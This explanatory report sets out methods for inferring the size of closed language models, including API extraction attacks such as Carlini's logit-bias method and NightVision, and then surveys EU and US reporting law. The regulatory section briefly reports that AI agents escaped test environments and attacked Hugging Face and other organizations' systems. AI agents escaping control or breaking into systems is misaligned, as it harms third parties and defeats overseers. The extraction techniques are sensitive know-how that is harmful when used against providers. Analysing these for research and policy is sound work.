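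Wrong answers can also help show whether two models share their weights. Models trained independently almost never give the same wrong answer to an obscure question, while models that share weights do so on roughly 30 to 55% of the questions that both get wrong. For GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro the figure is 56%, so they are probably the same model with different settings, and their two size estimates amount to one measurement. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, each version shares less than 10% of its wrong answers with the next, which is consistent with separate training runs. These comparisons are suggestive at best, because each uses only 11 to 48 questions.

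### Why ten trillion is outside the calibrated range

The largest model in Li's calibration is DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters. The only others near that size are Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, with about one trillion each. Any estimate of ten trillion therefore assumes that the line stays straight up to about six times the size of the largest model used to fit it. DeepSeek V4 Pro is also a somewhat weak calibration point, since the test estimates it at about a tenth of its real size when it runs without reasoning. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 came out too late for the July version. Adding them would extend the calibrated range to 2.8 trillion, which is still far below ten trillion.

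The test also starts to run out of questions that can distinguish the largest models. According to the formula, a model with ten trillion parameters should score about 88%. Models of that size all get nearly every question in the easy tiers right, so those tiers don't help tell them apart. On tier 7, the best models score 22 to 28%, some of it by luck, since a model that has never encountered Tadekho Hill can still guess Canada. If a model answered every question in the first six tiers and 28% of the seventh, its score would be just under 90%, equivalent to about 13 trillion parameters. The test could measure larger models only if they scored higher on tier 7.

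Tier 6 should be the most useful for distinguishing models between one and ten trillion parameters, but it consists of questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro can answer and Kimi K2.5 can't. The upper part of the scale is thus tied to a closed model of unknown size. Li excludes the Gemini 3 models from the main estimates because they would do well on tier 6 by construction.

Li estimates that Claude Fable 5 has 3.5 trillion parameters, with an interval of 1.1 to 11.2 trillion. This interval includes the "industry estimates" of about five trillion. The test can offer some evidence that Fable 5 is larger than most of its competitors, but it is too imprecise to distinguish a model of five trillion parameters from one of ten trillion. Li gives no estimate for Mythos 5.

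### Completing famous texts

Results from questions about obscure facts depend on what each developer happened to include in the training data. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) instead uses texts that practically every developer must have included, such as the Bible, *Hamlet*, *Alice in Wonderland* and the US Constitution. The model receives a fragment of 4 to 24 words from one of 37 such texts and must give the next word. Larger models get more words right.

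For each text and each of six fragment lengths, Nikolić samples 100 positions and asks the model for the next word in five different phrasings, counting the answer as correct if any of the five is right. Four obscure texts serve as a baseline for how well the model predicts words it hasn't memorized. Testing all 41 texts takes 123,000 prompts per model (100 × 6 × 5 × 41), but the prompts are short, so the whole test uses only a few million tokens.

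The method rests on two assumptions. The first is that the famous texts are about equally common in every developer's training data. Nikolić can't inspect that data but finds that models largely agree on which famous texts are easier to complete, with an average rank correlation of 0.91. For the obscure texts the correlation is only 0.43, as one would expect if exposure to them varied at random. The second assumption is that size matters more than all other differences between the models. The main evidence for this is that the method works on models of known size.

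Nikolić gets a minimum size in two ways and uses the higher one:

- A statistical technique called principal component analysis condenses the 444 accuracy figures for each model into the single weighted score, z, on which the models differ most. Among 19 dense open-weight models of 8 to 405 billion parameters, size is roughly 41 billion × e^(0.62z). When Nikolić left out each model in turn, every estimate was within a factor of two, so half the estimate serves as the minimum.
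- In the second method, Nikolić compares the model with each of the 19 dense models, text by text. If neither were better, each would be equally likely to come out ahead on any given text. When the unknown model's lead is too consistent for chance, Nikolić concludes that it is the larger of the two. The largest model it beats sets the minimum. In comparisons among the dense models, about 90% of such conclusions were correct.

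Nikolić then applied both methods to 16 open-weight mixture-of-experts models that had played no part in the calibration. The minimum was below the true size in all 16 cases, but often far below, as these five show (in billions of parameters):

| Model | True total | Inferred minimum | Share of true total |
|---|---|---|---|
| WizardLM-2 8x22B | 176 | 151 | 86% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 670 | 405 | 60% |
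| Kimi K2.5 | 1,000 | 405 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 400 | 111 | 28% |
| MiMo-V2-Pro | 1,000 | 111 | 11% |

The bounds are so loose partly because of the calibration. Comparison with other models can never give a minimum above 405 billion parameters, because the set contains no larger dense model. But the share also varies too much for any single factor to convert the minimum into the true size.

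The bounds are probably less secure than 16 successes out of 16 suggest. Nikolić argues that a mixture of experts can't perform better on this test than a dense model with the same total, because it uses only some of its parameters for each word. WizardLM-2 is a counterexample, with an estimate before halving of 302 billion parameters, well above its true 176 billion. The minimum was valid only because the safety factor halved the estimate to 151 billion. Another unusual model could exceed that margin.

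Among closed models, Claude Opus 4.6 has the highest minimum, at 433 billion parameters. Li's estimate for the same model with reasoning switched on is 1.6 trillion, which is compatible with that minimum. Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.6 both have a minimum of 405 billion, the highest that the comparison with dense models can produce. The two methods give conflicting results for Anthropic's small Haiku models. Haiku 4.5 scores lower than Claude 3.5 Haiku in Li's test and so appears smaller, but Nikolić's minimum is higher for Haiku 4.5, at 49 billion compared with 35 billion. Refusals probably explain the difference, since models are unlikely to refuse to complete a line of Shakespeare.

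GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 all have a minimum of 111 billion parameters. Nikolić takes this as a sign that OpenAI improved its models without making them larger, but models with the same minimum can differ in size. Llama 4 Maverick and MiMo-V2-Pro also share a minimum of 111 billion, although one is two and a half times the size of the other.

The method works only with reasoning turned off, because a model could otherwise work towards the next word step by step. This rules out Google's Gemini Pro models and OpenAI's o-series. The method would also underestimate the size of a model trained not to reproduce famous texts, perhaps because of copyright disputes.

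### Working out a model's internal width

A different kind of method measures the model's dimensions. To choose the next token, a language model multiplies its final list of internal numbers by the vocabulary matrix, which produces one score for every token in the vocabulary. The list might contain 4,096 numbers (the model's width) and the vocabulary more than 100,000 tokens, so all the scores are combinations of 4,096 underlying numbers. Anyone who collects the complete scores for many different prompts will find that, after the first 4,096 sets, every further set is a combination of the earlier ones, so the number of independent sets equals the width.

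*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Carlini and colleagues used this in 2024 to recover the width of models behind commercial services. Finlayson and colleagues published a similar attack at about the same time. The services didn't show complete scores, but they let customers raise or lower the score of a chosen token, a feature called logit bias. Lowering one token's score by 1 makes every other token slightly more likely. If the token had a probability of 10%, the probability of the most likely token rises by a factor of 1.067. Carlini and colleagues could work backwards from this increase to find the token's probability without seeing it, and repeat this for the entire vocabulary. They could also recover the vocabulary matrix, up to a rotation.

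Providers have since removed or restricted logit bias, so these attacks no longer work on most commercial services. Many services still show the probability of the token that the model generated. In July 2026, Ellis and colleagues published NightVision, a slower attack that needs only this probability.

NightVision begins with prompts made of odd mixtures of characters, such as emoji, Braille and mathematical symbols. These prompts have no obvious continuation, so the model generates a wide variety of tokens. Ellis and colleagues repeat each prompt up to a million times, collecting the probabilities of many different tokens one at a time. They keep only the tokens that appeared after nearly all of the prompts, which gives a complete table of probabilities for a limited part of the vocabulary. If the table has more rows and columns than the model's width, its number of independent rows reveals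 the width, as in the earlier attacks.

The second step uses response time. When a prompt is very long and the answer very short, the model spends most of its time on attention, and this time grows roughly as

number of layers × width × (prompt length)².

Ellis and colleagues measure the times for open-weight models with known dimensions, fit a line and use it to work out the number of layers in the unknown model. The width and number of layers then give the number of parameters, if the model's other proportions match those of Meta's Llama 3 8B. With these proportions, each layer has about 13 × width² parameters, so a model with a width of 4,096 and 32 layers has about 7 billion parameters, or about 8 billion including those for the vocabulary.

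NightVision was tested on 32 open-weight models with up to 30 billion parameters. Its estimate of the width was off by 23% on average and exactly right for four models. For models above about three billion parameters, its estimate of the parameter count was off by an average of 53% when the true width was known and about 65% when it used its own estimate of the width. For smaller models, the parameter estimates were often off by more than 100%, because attention takes up too little of the response time.

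The formula would fail for the largest models even if the measurements were perfect, because the number of experts can't be worked out from width and depth. Qwen3.8 has 92 layers and a width of 8,192, from which the formula gives about 80 billion parameters plus the vocabulary. The model has 2.4 trillion, because each expert layer contains 512 experts where the formula allows for only one feed-forward block. Ellis and colleagues measured response times on their own systems and haven't tested the timing step on mixture-of-experts models in real services, where other customers' requests and unknown hardware would affect the results.

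NightVision is also expensive. It needs between 10¹¹ and 10¹² tokens per model, with a median of about 4 × 10¹¹, which is 12 to 190 times as many as the attack by Carlini and colleagues needs. Wider models need more samples. At GPT-5.4's input price of $2.50 per million tokens, the median would cost about $1 million, while Nikolić's few million tokens would cost perhaps $10. A provider would presumably also notice a customer sending billions of nonsensical requests.

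### Comparing the methods

For a suspected ten-trillion-parameter model, Li's test is the most informative of these because it responds to total parameters and has at least some calibration above a trillion. Li suggests combining it with estimates from price and speed. The methods have different sources of error, since batching and profit margins don't affect recall and refusals don't affect speed. Together they could also give a rough idea of both the total and the active parameter count. A combined estimate would still need open-weight models of several trillion parameters for calibration.

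The table covers the methods that still work without logit bias. "Largest model tested" means the largest one of known size.

| Method | Access needed | Quantity measured | Error | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure facts (Li) | Text answers | Share of obscure questions answered correctly, converted to total parameters | Median factor of 1.48; 90% interval a factor of 3.2 each way; more with refusals or another scoring rule | 1.6 trillion |
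| Famous texts (Nikolić) | Text answers, with reasoning off | Accuracy in predicting the next word, converted to a minimum size | Within a factor of 2 for dense models; minimum at 11–86% of the true total for mixtures of experts | 1 trillion |
| NightVision, width (Ellis and colleagues) | Probability of each generated token | Number of independent rows in a table of probabilities | 23% on average | 30 billion |
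| NightVision, parameters (Ellis and colleagues) | The same, plus response times | Time to process long prompts, combined with the estimated width | About 65% on average | 30 billion |

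## What the European Union requires developers to report

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep each model's parameter count on file and give it to the European Commission on request. The Act defines general-purpose models as those that can perform a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into their products. The Commission's AI Office supervises the developers. The Act doesn't require anyone to publish the count, and outsiders can only infer a closed model's size from its price, speed or answers.

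### Four duties in the Act

The European Commission publishes the current text of the Act online, and its pages *Article 52* and *Article 53* contain four duties that could bring a model's size to light:

| Duty | Who receives the information | When | Does it cover the parameter count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation | Nobody, until an authority asks | From the model's release on the EU market | Yes |
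| Hand over documentation | The AI Office and national authorities on request; companies building on the model without a request | After release | Yes |
| Notify the Commission | The Commission | Within two weeks of passing 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that the model will pass it | No |
| Publish | Everyone | On release | No, only a summary of the training content |

Annex XI lists the minimum content of the technical file for the authorities, and Annex XII lists the minimum information for "downstream providers", the companies that build the model into their own systems. Both include "the architecture and number of parameters", as Springlex's *Annex 11* and the European Commission's *Annex XII* show. Neither annex specifies whether this means total or active parameters.

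The notice to the Commission only has to contain what is needed to show that the model meets the compute condition. A developer could show this from chip-hours, without giving a parameter count. If it used the 6ND rule instead, it would have to give the number of active parameters, but not the total.

Developers of open-weight models under a free licence don't have to keep or share this documentation unless the model poses systemic risk. The size of an open-weight model is public anyway.

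### What the documentation form asks for

The annexes don't specify how precise the count must be. That detail comes from the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide by independent experts, which the Commission published in July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board have accepted it as an adequate way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Oliver and Bommasani, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter*, set out the information that signatories must document, and the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* is a version that developers can fill in. These are the entries related to size:

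| Entry | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | At least two significant figures | Range | Range |
| Active parameters | No entry | No entry | No entry |
| Training compute | At least two significant figures | Order of magnitude | – |
| Amount of training data | At least two significant figures | At least one significant figure | – |
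| Training time | Days and chip-days | Range | – |
| Compute for a sample task | At least two significant figures | At least two significant figures | – |

The AI Office is thus the only recipient of the exact total. A ten-trillion-parameter model would appear there as 1.0 × 10¹³.

National authorities and downstream companies learn only which of eight ranges a model's total parameter count falls into. The top range is "more than 1 trillion", so they couldn't tell a model with 1.05 trillion parameters from one with ten trillion. The six largest language models of 2026 with a published size are all in this range. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, with 962 billion parameters, falls just below it. Few models had a published size above a trillion when the experts wrote the Code, so the ranges probably seemed wide enough.

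A range appears to be less than Annex XII requires, since the annex specifies the *number* of parameters. The likely justification is that Article 53 makes the duty to inform downstream companies subject to trade secret protection. The Commission has accepted the Code, so signatories can presumably rely on the ranges, although Oliver and Bommasani point out that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

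The form has no entry for active parameters, but this matters less because the AI Office can estimate the number from other entries, for example by applying the 6ND rule to the training compute and the amount of data. The estimate can be wrong if the developer trained on some of the data more than once, because the form asks for the size of the dataset, not the number of tokens processed.

The entry for a sample task is more useful. Developers state how much compute the model needs for a task they choose, and the suggested task is generating 100,000 tokens. If a ten-trillion-parameter model had 354 billion active parameters, this would take about 7.1 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, leaving out attention. Dividing that figure by 2 × 100,000 recovers the active parameter count. National authorities can get this entry at the same precision as the AI Office, so they could know a large model's active parameter count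 much more precisely than its total.

Training compute is harder to compare between developers. The Commission can adopt binding rules for measuring it, but until it does, developers are to describe their own method on the form.

#### Who has to ask, and who may tell

The AI Office receives information from the completed form only when it asks for it. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, and cover only the entries strictly necessary for the Office's tasks at the time. National authorities have to go through the AI Office, which they would typically do to check a high-risk system, such as one for screening job applicants, that one company has built on another's model.

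Only downstream companies are entitled to their part of the form without asking. They can also request further information if they need it to understand the model's capabilities and limits, and a signatory must normally answer within 14 days.

Every recipient must respect the confidentiality rules in Article 78 of the Act, which protect trade secrets. If officials had seen the exact figure for Anthropic's Mythos 5, for example, they presumably couldn't publicly correct the "industry estimate" of eight trillion parameters. Signatories must keep each version of the documentation until ten years after the model's release, but the Code only encourages them to consider publishing any of it.

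### The two compute lines and the notice to the Commission

These duties apply only to general-purpose models. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission treats training compute above 10²³ FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose, provided it can generate language, or images or video from text. *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), an earlier set of answers from the Commission, refers to a billion parameters as a sign of generality. By the 6ND rule, a model of that size would reach 10²³ FLOP after about 17 trillion training tokens. Training GPT-3 took about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020, so any model of a trillion parameters or more that a company is likely to sell as a chatbot is well above the 10²³ FLOP threshold.

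The second threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Act presumes that a model above it has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. The developer then has additional duties under Article 55. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) lists these duties, which do not include reporting the model's size: evaluating the model, testing it against deliberate attacks, assessing and reducing its risks, reporting serious incidents to the Commission, and protecting it against theft and misuse.

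Microsoft's two recent models fall on either side of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Pre-training and mid-training of MAI-Thinking-1 took about 7.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is close enough to the threshold that the model's status could depend on which computation the rules count. MAI-Base-2 probably took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in pre-training alone.

Article 52 requires the developer to notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold is met or "it becomes known that it will be met". A company that has reserved tens of thousands of chips for a large run will usually know that it will pass the threshold long before training ends. The Commission likewise says, in its answer on *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, that developers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. The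 Commission can therefore learn of a very large run while the model is still in training, earlier than any of the documentation duties would allow.

Developers can argue in the notice that their model poses no systemic risk despite its compute. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk.

#### Designation, where parameters do count

The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk when its developer hasn't notified it or when the model's training compute is below the threshold. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists the criteria, and the first is the number of parameters. The others include the quality or size of the training data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, and the number of business and private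 users.

This is the only place where a large parameter count can directly affect a model's legal status, though the annex sets no minimum count. Parameter count could matter most for models trained with little compute for their size, such as those with DeepSeek's large lookup tables. A developer that disagrees with a designation must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment, and must give new reasons.

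The Commission must publish a list of all models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, again subject to the protection of trade secrets. No official list appears to have been published as of early December 2026. A list would confirm which models the Commission regards as posing systemic risk and, in most cases, that their compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. It wouldn't have to include the models' sizes.

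### Signatories and other developers

The European Commission lists 21 companies and organizations that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are not on the list.

Of the developers with reported or announced models of around ten trillion parameters, Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to documenting the exact total number of parameters in any general-purpose model they release in the EU. xAI hasn't, because the form is part of the transparency chapter, which it didn't sign. ByteDance hasn't signed any chapter.

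Developers that don't sign the Code are still subject to the Act. They have to show by "alternative adequate means" that they comply, and the Commission assesses whether those means are adequate. EdLaw's *General-purpose AI models* gives the same rule for the additional duties under Article 55. xAI must therefore record the number of parameters in its technical file, but it can choose another format. It also can't simply rely on the Code's ranges when it informs downstream companies, and the wording of Annex XII seems to entitle them to the actual number. This may change little, since Musk tends to announce the sizes of xAI's models anyway.

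The same rules apply to developers outside Europe. Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable* explains that the Act covers a company that places a model on the EU market under its own name, wherever it is based.

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market into compliance. The AI Office may not be able to insist on a complete file before then for some of the closed models that outsiders have tried hardest to measure, such as GPT-4o.

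### Models that are not on the EU market

Most of the ten-trillion-parameter models in the news were still in training when the claims about them appeared. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which Springlex's *Annex 12* quotes, excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. The documentation duties therefore don't apply to these models yet.

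Use inside the company is more complicated. According to the European Commission, a model also counts as placed on the market if its developer builds it into an AI system of its own and puts that system into service. There is an exception for internal use, but only if all of these conditions hold:

- The company uses the model purely for internal processes that aren't essential for providing a product or service to others.
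- The use doesn't affect people's rights.
- The model doesn't pose systemic risk.

A model above 10²⁵ FLOP will normally fail the last condition. A company that used such a model for its own work in the EU could therefore be subject to the full set of duties even if it never sold access to the model. But the Act defines putting a system into service as supplying it for use in the Union, so a laboratory that used its largest model only at its offices in California would probably have no duties under the Act.

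The definition is also hard to reconcile with the notice requirement in Article 52. If a model in training isn't yet legally a general-purpose model, it is unclear how its developer can have a duty to report it. The Commission evidently thinks the duty exists, since otherwise the words "it becomes known that it will be met" would have little effect. A developer that planned to sell its model in the EU would be taking a risk by not reporting it, but one with no such plans has a fairly good argument that it needn't notify anyone.

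A similar dispute arose over models in testing. In mid-July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then revealed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organizations during tests. In October, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disputed whether the Act covered these incidents. Some of them think it covers only models already on the market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A Commission official replied that it wouldn't apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market.

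Taken literally, that answer would put a ten-trillion-parameter model outside the rules as long as it stayed in its test environment. This contradicts the Commission's account of the notice. The official may have been thinking only of safety duties and incidents. Punto Informatico expects that the broad interpretation could lead to the first legal disputes between the Commission and the companies.

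### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission had no power to enforce these duties. The AI Office collected information from developers and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with them. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, demand access to a model to evaluate it, and order a developer to reduce risks. It can also restrict a model's availability or have it withdrawn from the market. The Commission says that dialogues remain its first choice and that it may use the new powers where dialogues aren't sufficient.

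The European Commission's *Article 91* lets the Commission demand all the documentation that the Act requires, including the parameter count, and anything else it needs to check compliance. The developer "shall supply the information requested". The European Commission's *Article 101* lets the Commission fine a developer for ignoring a request or for giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, such as understating its model's size. These rules do not penalise false figures on social media. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million.

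The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that took effect days before enforcement began, seems not to have changed these requirements. The Commission marks amended passages in its online text, and Articles 51 to 53, 91 and 101 have no such marks. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the package mainly postponed the rules on high-risk systems, to December 2027 and August 2028, and banned systems that generate child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The Commission had also proposed giving the AI Office more of the oversight of AI systems built on general-purpose models.

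#### The first requests for information

The AI Office used its new powers within the month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler's firm represents developers in dealings with the AI Office, so it is more likely to have seen the letters. 29 August was a Saturday, and Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, posted about the requests on LinkedIn that weekend, which may explain the difference.

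On 1 September the Commission confirmed that it had written to more than 30 companies but didn't name them, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). Virkkunen later said that about ten developers of the most advanced models had received questions on safety and about 20 companies had received questions on copyright and training data. She confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients, though TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* doesn't name the Chinese ones. Mondaq, however, reports more than 30 companies in the copyright group alone.

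The safety questions were about protecting models, having outside experts evaluate them and monitoring them after release. The other group had to explain how they comply with copyright law and provide the missing summaries of their training data. None of the public accounts mentions a question about parameters or training compute. The AI Office could still have asked for these figures, because the letters aren't public and Mätzler writes that the office expects developers to have their documentation ready and to have checked whether their models pose systemic risk.

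It isn't entirely clear how binding these requests were. They were titled "Simple request for information", and a Commission spokesman used the same phrase, according to TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*. Mondaq explains that companies don't have to answer a simple request about an AI *system*, although they can be fined for answering incorrectly. For general-purpose *models*, however, Article 91 doesn't distinguish simple requests from binding ones, and Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply. As the Act is worded, the recipients had to answer, and Mondaq also describes the requests as legally binding.

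The AI Office received answers and was still analysing them in November. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and which had taken place in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Virkkunen spoke of investigations as a possible next step, although some media had described the Commission's inquiries as an investigation in October.

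She asked again because the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, even though both companies had reported incidents as the Act requires. She added that the companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. A developer can hardly overlook a training run that occupies tens of thousands of chips for months, however, so ignorance would be a poor excuse for failing to notify the Commission of one. But the Commission depends on the developer to send that notice and has few other ways to find out about an unannounced run. These include the AI Office's whistleblower tool for people inside the companies and its reporting channel for companies that build on their models.

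## What United States law and voluntary agreements reveal

The United States has no equivalent of the EU's documentation form, on which developers record a model's exact parameter count for the AI Office. The main American laws on large models use training compute to decide which developers have duties, but none requires developers to report their compute or parameter counts. The closest equivalent was a short-lived federal rule on very large training runs.

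### The federal rule of 2023 to 2025

President Joe Biden issued Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It directed the Department of Commerce to collect reports from companies whose training runs used more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Companies had to report their current and planned training, how they protected that training from intruders, who held the finished weights and how the model performed in red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour.

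Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and computing power. A cluster counted if its theoretical peak was at least 10²⁰ operations a second. Reaching that threshold would take 40,000 GB200 chips at the 16-bit peak Microsoft gives for them, so neither the 8,192 chips used for MAI-Thinking-1 nor the 16,000 used for MAI-Base-2 would have qualified.

The order used parameter count only as part of its definition of "dual-use foundation models", which had to have at least tens of billions of parameters. A company might therefore have had to consider whether its model was large enough, but the order didn't list parameter counts among the things to report.

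In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent version, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The bureau's press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), mentions reports on development activities, cybersecurity and red-teaming results. Companies would have reported every quarter and answered the bureau's follow-up questions, according to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*. The proposal also covered training runs that a company planned to start within six months.

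The follow-up questions could easily have included a model's size, but the public would still have learned little. The bureau planned to collect the information through surveys of the defence industry, as Barker explains in *Commerce BIS Proposes Rule to Require Reporting From Companies*, and the answers to such surveys are confidential.

President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The Commerce Department hadn't adopted the proposed rule by then, and the revocation removed the instruction it was based on. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, now lists the order as defunct. The states later copied the figure of 10²⁶ operations, but not the duty to tell the government about a training run before it starts or while it is under way.

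A newer order, Executive Order 14409 of 2026, tests for cyber capabilities instead. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a classified benchmarking process is to determine whether those capabilities make a system a "covered frontier model". The order set a deadline of 1 August 2026 for defining the term. A ten-trillion-parameter model that was poor at hacking would presumably not be covered, while a much smaller model skilled at it could be. Outsiders would have trouble checking the results because the benchmarks are classified.

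### The trigger in the three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier models. The three laws share most of their definitions and structure, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine points out in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). All three define a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Microsoft's MAI-Base-2 exceeds the EU's threshold after pre-training alone, but the state laws would apply only if post-training used more than three times as much compute as pre-training.

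The laws specify which compute counts in more detail than the EU's Act does. They count the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. They don't mention experiments, so test runs like those Microsoft used to compare data mixtures apparently would not count.

The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A well-funded start-up with few customers could train a model above the compute threshold and have only the lighter duties.

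Developers work out for themselves whether they are covered. The laws don't require them to show their calculation or to notify anyone when a particular model passes 10²⁶ operations, whereas Article 52 of the EU's Act requires notification at 10²⁵. By 1 January 2027, and annually after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions in the state's law. Among other things, it must consider whether someone other than the developer can verify that a model is covered.

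### What California's SB 53 brings out

Only California's law, SB 53, was in force in 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) contains the full text. One of the two kinds of publication it requires is a framework in which a large developer explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The act defines this as the risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that helps make weapons of mass destruction, commits serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

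The second publication is a transparency report for each new frontier model, due by the time the developer releases it. For all frontier developers, the report must contain:

- the developer's website and a way to contact it
- the release date
- the languages and types of output that the model supports
- its intended uses and any general restrictions on use

Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators and any other steps they took under their framework. Neither list includes the number of parameters, the training compute or the amount of training data. A system card that covers the required points is enough, so even a long one can lawfully omit the model's size.

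The act does define a "model weight" as "a numerical parameter in a frontier model" that training adjusts, so a parameter count is the number of model weights. But the act uses the term only in rules about protecting weights from theft and reporting their theft or alteration.

A transparency report is good evidence that a model's compute exceeded 10²⁶ operations only if the developer states that SB 53 required the report. The law requires these reports only above that threshold, but developers published system cards before it existed and also publish them for models it may not cover.

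#### Confidential summaries of internal use

Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their frontier models internally. These summaries are due every three months, unless the developer chooses another reasonable schedule and tells the office in writing. They are the only regular reports under SB 53 that can cover a model whose existence is not public.

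The summaries cover risk, and a developer can write one without stating the model's size. The office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and the state's public records law doesn't apply to the summaries. A model still in pre-training is also unlikely to be in internal use, so the first summary about it might not arrive until training is well advanced.

A company becomes a frontier developer under the act as soon as it starts a run it intends to take past 10²⁶ operations. Its framework and the rules on incidents can therefore apply before it releases anything. But the act doesn't require it to announce the run, and the transparency report isn't due until the model is released, so a company that keeps the model unreleased doesn't have to publish a report on it.

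Developers must report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report must include a date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. Starting in 2027, the office will publish anonymized totals each year, which won't identify individual models.

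Two further clauses limit what the public can learn. Developers can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, as long as they describe the kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. A developer could therefore redact a parameter count from its published framework. The act also bans false statements only about catastrophic risk and compliance with the framework, so an executive who exaggerated a model's parameter count on social media would normally not violate it.

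### New York and Illinois: developers on a public list

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the New York law on 27 March 2026, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

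The transparency reports have the same contents as in California. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, requires developers to send the confidential summaries and incident reports to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and need the office's agreement to send summaries less often than every three months. The office can share the summaries with other government bodies. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the recipient is the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and incident reports also go to the state's attorney general.

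Both states also require a large developer to have a disclosure statement on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in that state. The statement must identify the company, its offices, its main owners and three contact people. Neither law lists a parameter count or a compute figure among the required contents.

However, the authorities in both states could ask for a model's size without a new law, because the statement must contain "all the information required by" the office or agency, which also designs the form. New York's office can also consider further reporting requirements if it decides that they would help safety and transparency. SB 53 doesn't seem to give California's Office of Emergency Services a similar power.

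Each state will publish a list of the large developers that have filed. The lists will include only companies that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, so they will give outsiders official but very rough information about compute. They will name companies rather than models. A company that has already filed for one model doesn't have to file again when it starts a run ten times as large, unless the information on the form has changed. If an authority added the size of the largest current run to the form, developers would therefore have to update it when that size changed.

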